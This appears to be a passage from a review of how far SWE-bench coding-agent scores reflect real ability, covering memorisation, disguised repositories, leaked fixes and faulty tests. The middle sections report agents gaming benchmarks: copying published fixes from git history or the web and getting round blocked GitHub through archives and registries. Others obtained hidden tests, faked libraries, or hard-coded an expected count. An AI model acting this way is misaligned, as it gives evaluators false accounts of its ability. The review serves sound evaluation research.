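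The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of Verified's tasks. For other popular Python projects, the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 53%, but the chart in the paper's latest version shows 56%. The table's averages are means of the ten models' results in that version. The last column leaves out issues that mention a file path or an import statement, since these can reveal the correct file.

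| Tasks | Lowest and highest model | Average | Average without path hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues from SWE-bench repositories | 43–59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Other popular Python repositories | 46–56% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The lower figures are better evidence of familiarity than the gap between 76% and 53%, which later papers tend to quote. Models named the right file for half of the newer issues, whose fixes they were less likely to have seen. To do this, they had to know the project's layout or infer the path from the issue and the usual naming conventions of Python projects.

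The other 17 points on Verified look more like memory of particular issues. Models did about equally well on new issues from SWE-bench's 12 repositories and on issues from other famous projects, which is evidence against Liang and colleagues' view that overfitting to those 12 repositories explains part of the gap. Verified's clearer issues don't explain much of it either, because models did nearly as well on SWE-bench tasks outside Verified.

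These results are now mostly of historical interest because the newest models tested, o3 and Claude Opus 4, date from spring 2025. The test also measured models' knowledge but not how much that knowledge helps an agent that can search the code itself.

In a second study, *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) asked Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to list the files that a fix would change. Given only the issue text, the models named all the right files more than five times as often on Verified as on BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other repositories. The researchers concluded that the models had probably seen Verified's tasks in training.

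But naming all the files is much easier when there is only one, and *RepoMirage* (2026) cites earlier work showing that over 80% of Verified's tasks require edits to a single file. A fairer measure is how often a model named at least one right file, though this leans slightly the other way, because a fix spread over several files offers more chances of a hit. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including two sets of tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new issues:

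| Tasks | Issue text only | Issue text and list of files |
|---|---|---|
| Verified (500 tasks) | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Claude's advantage on Verified shrank when the model was given a list of file names, and disappeared in the comparison with the January tasks. An agent can get such a list with its first command, so remembering where files are may save it a few steps without determining whether it solves the task.

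### Answering and editing from memory

Models can also remember what people have written about a project. *Beyond Code Snippets* (Alebachew, Vaishampayan et al., 2026) collected 1,318 questions about 134 open-source Java projects from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, and tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 482 of them. The models were about 58% accurate without access to the code, and the best method of retrieving relevant code raised this to only about 64%.

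Accuracy was lower on questions posted after the models' training cutoff, and many high-scoring answers repeated Stack Overflow word for word. Much of the 58% therefore seems to come from remembering answers, which is closer to training contamination than to a maintainer's knowledge of the code.

There is some evidence that newer models know the code itself. Adkins and Trapaidze (2026), in *The Recall Trap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each issue in Verified with 12 snippets of code and no tools. The model had to return edits that quoted the existing lines exactly. In one version of the experiment, the snippets for 79% of the tasks contained none of the lines that the gold patch changes, yet the model solved 35% of those tasks. It also solved nine of the 60 tasks whose snippets left out the file that needed editing. Some of these fixes may have changed lines shown in the snippets or quoted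 in the issue, but the model had probably memorized parts of some files.

Adkins and Trapaidze mainly wanted to know how best to choose the 12 snippets. Taking several from each of about five files, instead of one from each of about 12, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate from 39.2% to 46.8%. If the extra lines had helped mainly by helping the model recall code from its training data, the gain should have been largest for the most popular repositories, which presumably appear most often in that data.

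They found almost no correlation between the gain and a repository's stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes (about 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). The gain was 9 points for Astropy, which has about 4,000 stars, and 10 points for scikit-learn, which has about 60,000. As they point out, this can't rule out memorization, because every repository in Verified is popular. A model may know all 12 so well that extra popularity makes no difference.

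### Disguising the repository

The most direct way to measure what familiarity adds to a pass rate is to make familiar code look unfamiliar. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did this to the repositories in Verified and ran the same agents on the original and disguised versions. Their method, SchrodingerRepo, makes four changes:

- A language model rewrites the issue in different words, and a second model checks that no requirement has gone missing.
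- A translation layer renames the project's own files, classes and functions wherever the agent sees them. `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, for instance, and other names containing `Query` change to match. Python's built-in names and those of outside libraries stay the same. The layer translates the agent's commands back before they run.
- A program shuffles the functions, classes and methods in a file wherever their order doesn't affect how the code runs.
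- A coding agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks different but behaves the same way, bug included.

To save computing time, Chen and colleagues applied the last two changes only to files that the gold patch edits. They ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. Human reviewers also checked 100 random tasks for each kind of change. Each agent attempted three differently disguised versions of every task, and the pass rates for disguised tasks are averages over the three.

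| Version of the task | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% | 56.7% |
| Reworded issue | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% | |
| Renamed files and identifiers | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% | |
| Reordered code | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% | |
| Rewritten code | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% | |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% | 42.3% |
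| Drop with all four changes | 8.4 points | 11.2 points | 6.0 points | 14.4 points |

Gemini's drop isn't comparable with the others because Gemini attempted only 300 tasks, which Chen and colleagues chose for showing the strongest signs of leakage. If it had lost nothing on the other 200, its drop over the whole benchmark would have been 8.6 points. The three models that attempted all 500 tasks dropped by 6.0 to 11.2 points.

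Renaming had the largest effect. It accounts for all of DeepSeek's drop and most of GPT-5.1's, while rewording the issue made no difference to either GPT model.

The disguise also made agents take more actions per task. DeepSeek's average rose from 46 to 100, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 11 to 20. For both models, more than 80% of the extra actions were exploration, such as searching, reading files and running small experiments, rather than editing or testing.

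One Django task involves a bug in which the framework overwrites a user's display method. With the original names, the agent searched the right directory for the method name, found the faulty code almost at once and finished in 37 actions. With the disguise, it took 217 actions to submit the same patch. Chen and colleagues stopped agents after 250 actions, so some of the lost passes may be on tasks the agents could have solved with more actions.

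### Would the disguise confuse anyone?

Part of the drop may come from confusing names rather than lost familiarity, because good names help even a programmer who has never seen the project. `QuerySet` suggests a set of database queries, but its replacement, `LedgerSuite`, suggests accounting software. Some replacements keep more of the meaning, such as `storage_engine/object_models/entries` for the directory `db/models/fields` in the Django example.

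Chen and colleagues also disguised three projects outside SWE-bench and had agents answer questions about them. GPT-5.4 mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, and DeepSeek's from 73.0 to 72.4. The models may know these projects too, but the projects are less famous than Django, so GPT-5.4 mini's drop is some reason to think that renaming in itself makes the task harder.

To check whether the disguise makes tasks harder in general, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks that appeared after its release. The model can't have seen these fixes in training, so a lower pass rate would have suggested that the disguise itself was the cause. The pass rate stayed at 17.27%, equivalent to 19 solved tasks, with and without the disguise. The number of actions rose by only 8%, compared with 76% on Verified.

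Nineteen solved tasks are too few to settle the question. On Verified, GPT-5.4 mini lost about a quarter of its passes. The same proportion here would be four or five tasks, or about 4 percentage points. If the disguise changed the outcome of ten tasks, five in each direction, the pass rate would stay the same, but the 95% margin of error on the change would be about ±6 points, too wide to rule out a 4-point loss. The 19 tasks may also have been the easiest ones, where the issue leads straight to the bug and names matter little.

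The small rise in actions is better evidence that familiarity matters, because it draws on all 110 tasks, not just the solved ones. Chen and colleagues also report that the extra effort was greater in older, widely used repositories, which models are more likely to have seen in training. However, these results all come from one small model.

Even if the control is right, it doesn't show whether the disguise disrupts familiarity with the repository or memory of specific patches, since new names also make a remembered patch harder to use. When Chen and colleagues questioned the models beforehand, each showed signs of having seen more than 65% of Verified's tasks. Familiarity alone may therefore add less to scores than the measured drop suggests. It could also add more, since an agent might recognize Django despite the disguise.

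### How much of the rise could familiarity explain?

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified, 48 points above GPT-4o's 33.2% in August 2024. If disguising the repositories lowered Opus 4.5's score by 6 to 14 points, it would still score between 67% and 75%, at least twice GPT-4o's score. Familiarity would then explain between an eighth and a third of the rise, assuming that GPT-4o gained nothing from it.

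That calculation relies on guesswork, because Chen and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.5, which might lose more or less than the models they did test. Among the three models that attempted all 500 tasks, DeepSeek explored the most and lost the least, so agents that are good at navigating code may depend less on what they remember. Familiarity can matter a lot for weaker models. GPT-5.4 mini's original score is 14 points above GPT-4o's, and the disguise removes 11 of those points, although the two scores come from different harnesses.

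GPT-4o was already fairly familiar with these repositories and its score presumably benefited, so assuming it gained nothing overstates the sceptic's case. In Liang and colleagues' test, it named the right file for 62% of Verified's tasks without seeing any code, compared with 73% for the newer Claude Opus 4, which scored above 70% on SWE-bench as an agent.

Familiarity therefore explains part of the rise only if its effect has grown since then. Chen and colleagues tested no models from 2023 or 2024, so their results can't show whether it has. Running GPT-4o on the same disguised repositories would be a good first test.

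## Finding the published fix during the test

An agent needs only internet access or a copy of the repository that includes later versions to retrieve the answer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, pointed out in 2025 that using a fresh task doesn't prevent this once the fix is online.

### Where agents find the answers

Programmers usually store code in Git, a version-control system that keeps every saved version of a project with a note on what changed. To build a SWE-bench task, the benchmark's makers copy a project, often years after an issue was fixed, and return its files to their state before the fix. Unless they also delete the later history, the fix is still on the agent's disk, and the agent may be able to find it by searching for a word from the issue.

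The web also has copies of the fix in pull requests, benchmark files, and the package registries from which programmers install software, where newer releases contain the corrected code. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, cites a finding by Scale AI that models with search tools were looking up benchmark answers. When Scale blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

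Agents sometimes start looking for the answer only partway through a task. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026), a study from the code-editor company Cursor, describes a task about a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug using the copy of jq on the test machine, but that copy already included the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem, so it searched for the solution. In other runs, one agent found a web page that contained a task's hidden tests and gold patch, and another obtained the hidden tests and copied the error message they required into its code.

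### From rare to routine

In 2025, users reported on GitHub that agents could read the repositories' later history in SWE-bench, and then that SWE-bench Pro had the same leak, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). SWE-bench's maintainers removed that history from their test environments and did further clean-up work in early 2026.

Agents seem to have made little use of these leaks at first. Five models with internet access each attempted 498 Verified tasks once. CAISI had a language model search the records for uses of these leaks, and people checked the successful cases it found. OpenAI's o3 had solved two tasks after reading newer code, while the other four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, had solved none that way. Opus 4 sometimes looked at later changes in the history, but never at the fix for its own task. The two tasks account for only 0.4 percentage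 points of o3's score, though CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. If retrieval had a large effect on scores in 2026, most of that effect arose after these runs.

In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) of Poolside, a company that trains coding models, describe how training can produce this behaviour. Training that rewards any passing solution also rewards one the agent looked up. The Pro score of Poolside's Laguna M.1 model rose by 20%, to about 64%, over one weekend of reinforcement learning, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. The agent was finding the fixes in the repositories' history.

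With the history removed, the agent looked for the fix on GitHub. When the team blocked GitHub, it tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, though not always successfully. Adams and colleagues found the history leak in several related benchmarks and submitted repairs for Pro and one of the others.

Also in May 2026, Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, reported that Claude models were copying answers on Pro. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had each retrieved the fix from the repository's history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. Most other models ignored the history.

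### Cursor's audit

Cursor examined retrieval on a larger scale and then measured its effect on scores. An auditing model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on Pro, with Opus at its highest reasoning setting. Cursor gave the auditor the problem statement and everything the agent did, but not whether the patch passed. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out.

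In 57% of all runs, successful or not, Opus 4.8 found the merged pull request or the corrected file online and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository's history.

Cursor then reran the benchmark under closed conditions. It deleted the history before the agent started, restored it only for grading, and blocked internet access except to approved package registries.

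| Model | Open | Closed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

For Opus 4.6, the difference was less than one point, even though Datacurve found that the same model copied fixes in more than 12% of its runs. Opus 4.6 may have mostly copied fixes that it could have written anyway, or it may have behaved differently in Cursor's harness. Either way, the number of copied answers doesn't reliably show how much they inflate a score.

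### Why so much copying cost only 14 points

Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks, and 63% of those passes, or about 55% of all tasks, involved a retrieved fix. If the agent could have solved none of these tasks by itself, blocking access to the fixes would have cut its score to about 32%. Its score fell only to 73.0%, which implies that it could have solved roughly three-quarters of them unaided.

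In terms of the earlier formula, c is 0.55, q is 1 because these are all passes, and p′, the unaided pass rate on these tasks, is about 0.74:

0.55 × (1 − 0.74) ≈ 0.14

The agent passed about 71% of the remaining tasks. If these estimates are right, it looked up fixes for problems it could have solved as well as for ones it couldn't, perhaps because looking up a fix takes less work than writing one.

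The calculation assumes that closing the environment changed nothing else, but a direct count by Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI supports the result. They found that a leading model, which they don't name, had copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or 68%. The other 114 account for 15.6 points on the 731-task benchmark, close to the drop Cursor measured for Opus 4.8.

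Some of those 114 tasks might have failed on a second attempt even with GitHub available, because agents don't always repeat their successes. But judging by a similar experiment that Dan and colleagues cite, random variation can't explain most of the loss. When another team blocked leaks on Pro, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should have produced similar numbers in both directions.

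### How much of the gain disappears?

To explain rising scores, retrieval has to be worth more to newer models than to older ones. Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 similar tasks in nine programming languages, allow a direct comparison. These are the scores for three successive Claude models at their highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Open | Closed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
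| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 points |
| Gain from 4.6 to 4.8 | 14.8 points | 6.0 points | 8.9 points |

Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points under open conditions but by only 6.0 under closed conditions. About 60% of the gain therefore disappears, so the sceptic is mostly right about these two models. Unlike the evidence on memorization and familiarity, this comparison shows that the advantage from finding published fixes grew from one model to the next on the same tasks.

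The 60% figure is not very stable, however. At the "high" reasoning setting, two steps below the maximum, the gain falls from 7.0 points to 4.0, a loss of about 42%. The benchmark is also small. If Opus 4.8's closed score at the maximum setting had been three points (nine tasks) higher or lower, the share would have been about 40% or 80%.

On Pro, an estimated 40% to 45% or so of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 disappears, whether the Opus 4.6 score comes from Anthropic (53.4%) or CAIS (56.7%). The Opus 4.8 results are Cursor's. Because this estimate mixes scores from different harnesses, it is only a rough check on the Multilingual result.

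OpenAI's models don't show the same growth. At the "xhigh" reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points on Multilingual under closed conditions and the newer GPT-5.5 lost 3.4. But GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 under both conditions, so there was no gain that retrieval could explain. The difference between developers matters more for rankings. Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting led GPT-5.5 by 13.4 points with the answers available and by 7.6 without them.

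Over a longer period, retrieval explains a smaller share of the rise. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on Pro under the looser limits, 45 points below Opus 4.8's score in the open environment. If GPT-5 gained nothing from retrieval, as CAISI's results on Verified suggest, about 14 of those 45 points came from looking up answers. The other 31 points, just over two-thirds of the rise, remained when Cursor closed the environment. The two models' scores come from different harnesses, and some of the 31 points could come from memorized fixes.

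### Reasons for caution

Cursor sells a competing coding model and promotes its own benchmark, which uses non-public code, so it benefits when people distrust scores on public benchmarks. But its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on Pro of any model in the study, and Jain writes that Cursor doesn't treat the model's standard Pro score as reliable. He doesn't report checking the auditing model against human reviewers, but the open and closed scores don't depend on its judgments.

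Cursor's copies of the test environments also predated the SWE-bench maintainers' repair. Up-to-date copies would have given agents fewer chances to read a fix from the history. But removing the history alone would probably have had a limited effect, since Opus 4.8 took most of its answers on Pro from the web.

The results also depend on the prompt. Jain notes that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA ran three models on Multilingual after removing the later history from the repositories. In half of the experiments, they told the agents to work only from the repository provided and not to consult later code or use remembered solutions.

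| Model | Standard prompt, open | Standard prompt, closed | Independent work, open | Independent work, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

With the standard prompt, the models scored 9 to 13 points lower without network access, which fits Cursor's findings. A panel of three judge models found that Qwen had passed using a shortcut in 72.1% of its runs with network access, yet its score fell by only 12.7 points when that access was removed. The panel also counted writing code from memory as a shortcut, and it agreed with human reviewers about successful shortcuts 82% of the time. When instructed to work independently, each model scored about the same with or without network access.

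Some of the drop under closed conditions may come from losing legitimate resources rather than from removing inflation. Programmers at work can read documentation and the source code of their libraries, and a closed network blocks much of this. Adams and colleagues were reluctant to block GitHub partly for this reason. They also describe an agent that found a small program online while working on a related problem and used its approach without copying it, which is hard to call cheating.

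Ludwig and colleagues' agents did equally well with and without the web when told to work independently. But that instruction also confined them to the repository, so they may have stopped consulting documentation too. The results therefore don't show how much legitimate help matters. A better test would give agents the documentation while blocking later versions of the project they were fixing.

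Cursor's closed scores could also be too high, because Cursor left package registries available. CAISI had already caught agents using package managers to install newer releases and read the corrected code. If Opus 4.8 did the same, the true inflation is more than 14 points.

### Repairing the test environment

CAIS released a patched version of SWE-bench Pro that replaces each repository's history with a single snapshot and blocks GitHub. It warned that the official copies distributed with Harbor, the software it used to run the tests, might remain unpatched. It also warned that more powerful models might get around its fixes. Two evaluators can therefore both report "SWE-bench Pro" scores after giving agents very different access to the answers.

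Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, instead dropped Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June 2026. Some models had copied solutions from the repositories' history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. With DeepSWE in Pro's place, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73. The new tasks differed in other ways, so the leak may not explain the whole change. A later version of the index, 2.1, includes neither benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

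Dan and colleagues went further in their revision of Pro, called V2. They removed the repository's later history, and an agent can connect only to the language model that runs it while it works. The harness then applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the repository and grades it there. This last step was necessary because some agents that couldn't download a library made a fake version of it in their workspace, and their patches passed there but failed in the clean copy.

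Before the team closed the network, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs (5%), whereas Cursor's auditor had found Opus 4.8 copying fixes from the web in 57%. A newer, more capable model therefore won't necessarily retrieve more, although Opus 5 may not be less inclined to look for answers, since the prompts and harnesses differed.

With the network closed, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of V2's 642 tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. These scores aren't comparable with Opus 4.8's 73.0%, because Dan and colleagues also repaired or removed faulty tasks. But agents can now score close to 100% without looking up the published fix, though they could still have memorized some of the fixes.

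## Faulty tests and which way they bias scores

Bad hidden tests can give an agent the wrong score even if it has never seen an answer. SWE-bench has some tests that are too strict, which lower scores, and some that check too little, which raise them. This is largely because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular change to their own project, not to judge every other way of making it.

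### Correct solutions that fail

One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams Pylint draws to include the types declared in the code. The programmer who added this feature wrote a new function called `get_annotation` for part of the work, and the hidden tests import that function by name, though the issue never mentions it. An agent that adds the feature properly but names its function something else fails with an import error before the tests check anything.

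A task from SymPy has a different problem, which is that its hidden tests check for fixes the task description doesn't ask for. The description covers only a bug in `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p but misses the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The pull request that fixed this bug also resolved two other issues, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

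Both examples come from an audit of Verified that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they flagged. OpenAI concluded that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. In 49 of them, the tests required particular implementation details, as in the Pylint task. In 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention, as in the SymPy task. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

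The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to Verified as a whole. OpenAI chose tasks that o3, a strong model, kept failing, and unfair tests are likely to turn up among those. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. This selection also made low-coverage tests hard to find, because o3 would have passed most tasks that had them, so OpenAI would have left those tasks out.

Epoch AI had reached a milder verdict eight months earlier. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 invalid and estimated from this that 5% to 10% of the benchmark is faulty, a rate they called relatively low. They deliberately used a strict standard for validity. In one task they marked invalid, the issue reports a problem with negative hours and the tests also check negative minutes,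 which a careful programmer might have handled anyway.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found even fewer unfair rejections. In its March 2026 study, maintainers said they would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass Verified's tests. They also reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a patch they considered valid. With so few tasks, the true share could be as high as 19%, still well below 59.4%.

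These results can both be right. OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task was fair, while METR's maintainers judged whether a patch was good enough, and an agent can write a bad patch for an unfair task. The maintainers were also strict, accepting only 68% of the original human fixes. And METR's study used agents from 2024 and 2025, which still failed many fair tasks. As agents improve, unfair tests should account for a growing share of their remaining failures.

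### OpenAI's second reversal

After its audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified, which it had helped create, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Pro's designers had tried to prevent overly strict tests by listing requirements and function names in the task descriptions. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited Pro as well and withdrew its recommendation.

This time OpenAI started with the whole public set of 731 tasks. An automated filter checked each task's instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents with access to the code and tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed their own view before consulting the filter's analysis.

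| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Mainly low-coverage tests | about 30 (4.1%) | about 69 (9.4%) |
| All other faults | about 170 (23%) | about 180 (25%) |

The last row is the first row minus the second. It covers overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions, all of which make a task unfairly hard. The two reviews found similar rates of such tasks and differ mostly on tasks that are too easy to pass. The split is approximate because the engineers often found several faults in the same task. OpenAI may also have missed some faults in the 445 unflagged tasks, which it examined less closely.

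OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike both benchmarks. Anthropic held the record on Verified in February, and on Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% to 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to a table in R&D World. But the tasks are public, so the faults OpenAI described are easy to check.

### Wrong solutions that pass

Researchers had noticed low-coverage tests in the original SWE-bench earlier. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 patches by a GPT-4 agent that had passed all their tests. They judged 78 (31%) to be wrong, incomplete or aimed at the wrong part of the code.

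Some of these judgments look too harsh. One task was to make a Django data structure work with Python's `reversed()` function. Aleithan and colleagues classed the agent's patch as wrong because it reversed only the keys of the underlying dictionary, whereas the gold patch reversed the dictionary itself. But reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as described, should do the same thing.

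Aleithan and colleagues use the term "leaks" for solutions that already appear in the issue or its comments. Leaks are different from weak tests, since a patch that follows a correct suggestion is still correct. Brand and Denain reject the term because many open-source projects ask users to suggest a fix when they report a bug. Their list of what an agent receives in the standard setup doesn't include comments, so agents tested that way may never have seen some of these solutions. Suggested fixes make a benchmark easier, but the same suggestions were there in both 2023 and 2026.

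In Aleithan and colleagues' best-known result, the agent's score falls from 12.47% to 3.97%. The lower figure excludes suspected leaks, passes that got through weak tests, and 35 patches that the official results counted as solved but that had no confirmed pass in their logs. Removing only the 78 weak-test passes from the 251 confirmed passes lowers the score from 10.9% to 7.5%.

SWE-bench passes some wrong patches because it runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) also ran each project's other tests, and 7.8% of the passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified failed them.

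Wang and colleagues then had a language model write new tests to find differences in behaviour between the agents' patches and the gold patches. The tests exposed differences in 29.6% of passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches and found that 22 were certainly wrong. One was meant to fix a bug in which SymPy reported imaginary coordinates where there were none. The agent switched off the check in the mode where this happened, so SymPy would also accept coordinates that really were imaginary. Altogether, they estimate that 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated scores by about 6 percentage points.

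### Adding stronger tests

Later researchers tried to repair the tests automatically, with very different results. *UTBoost* (2025) reports 26 Verified tasks with insufficient tests, along with errors in how the harness read test results. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied UTBoost's added tests to 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents, and the tests rejected only 105. SWE-ABS's own tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%.

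Yu and colleagues first had GPT-5 generate tests for code that was related to the fix but that the existing tests never ran. They then had it write subtly wrong versions of the gold patch that still passed the tests, and add tests to catch those. With the new tests, the agents' scores fell by 14.6 points on average. A ByteDance system fell from first place to fifth, with its score dropping from 78.8% to 62.2%.

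A stronger test can easily become too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 of them required details specific to the gold patch. They corrected those tests, but when they left the 53 tasks out instead, the average loss was only 11.2 points.

Even their main example is debatable. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, and 25 agents' patches that skipped this step failed a new test in which the password wasn't text. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, doesn't mention such passwords.

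*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by working from the task description. An agent breaks the description down into requirements and looks for ones that a passing patch seems to violate. It writes a test for each, and keeps the test only if the gold patch passes and the patch under review fails. A second agent then discards any test that demands something the description doesn't ask for. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol twice on every task in Verified and in Pro's public set, at medium reasoning effort, and checked every passing patch this way.

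| Study | Agents | Passing patches judged wrong | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues, Verified | One GPT-4 agent | 22% | −5.0 points |
| Wang and colleagues, Verified | Three agents | 11% | about −6 points |
| Yu and colleagues, Verified | 30 leading agents | 20% | −14.6 points |
| Yao and colleagues, Verified | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6% | −6.1 points |
| Yao and colleagues, Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.2% | −15.0 points |

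Yao and colleagues compared the same model under the same method on both benchmarks, and Pro's tests look considerably weaker than Verified's in their results. Yu and colleagues also tried their method on 150 Pro tasks and found an average loss of 16.5 points, but they sampled only tasks that some agent had passed, so the loss over the whole benchmark would be smaller.

Some of Pro's tests check very little. One task required Navidrome, a music server, to keep track of each album's image files, which meant adding a column to its database and rescanning the music library. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the code that finds the images but never created the column, so Navidrome had nowhere to record them. The patch passed anyway, because the only graded test checks whether a folder scan finds a file called `cover.jpg`. Navidrome's existing database tests fail on this patch, but Pro doesn't run them for this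 task.

In another task, the agent had to count how many notes in a library catalogue couldn't be moved because of a conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's code always reported one failure, which matched the single conflict in the hidden test. Yao and colleagues point out that the task description mentions recording "one failure", and they make no claim about what the model intended, though the code looks like cheating.

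Handwritten tests don't seem to solve the problem either. On DeepSWE, whose creators wrote the tasks and tests from scratch, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing runs. Which runs are rejected also depends on the method. When Yao and colleagues applied Yu and colleagues' technique to DeepSWE and two smaller benchmarks, their own audit confirmed only about half of its rejections.

### Could weak tests explain the rise?

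Low-coverage tests can explain rising scores only if they inflate later scores more than earlier ones. On Verified, the difference seems to be small. The GPT-4 agent that Aleithan and colleagues studied passed 22.4% of the tasks, or 17.4% without the wrong and incomplete fixes. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 80.5%, or 74.4% after Yao and colleagues' audit. These corrections reduce the gap between the two agents from 58 points to 57.

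The comparison is rough because the two teams applied different standards. But if Yu and colleagues' harsher figure held for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fifth of its passes would be wrong and its corrected score would be about 65%, still 47 points above the GPT-4 agent's.

The tests missed a larger share of the stronger model's mistakes. If every patch that failed was really wrong, the tests let through about 6% of the GPT-4 agent's wrong patches and 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A stronger model's mistakes are probably subtler, which makes them harder for a weak test to detect. But a stronger model also makes far fewer mistakes, so the number of wrong passes hardly grows.

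Overly strict tests pull scores in the other direction. Let t be the share of tasks an agent really solves, n the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and f the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The reported score S is then

S = (1 − n)t + f(1 − t)

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, reports that Pro's tests produced 8% false positives and 25% false negatives in its own audit. It sells an alternative, so its numbers deserve some caution. If they mean that f is 0.08 and n is 0.25, the formula becomes

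S = 0.08 + 0.67t

Scores would range from 8% for an agent that solved nothing to 75% for one that solved everything. Faulty tests would overstate the ability of agents that solve less than about 24% of the tasks and understate that of agents that solve more. If the error rates stayed constant, scores on Pro would understate progress by about a third, so a real improvement of 10 points would show up as only 6.7.

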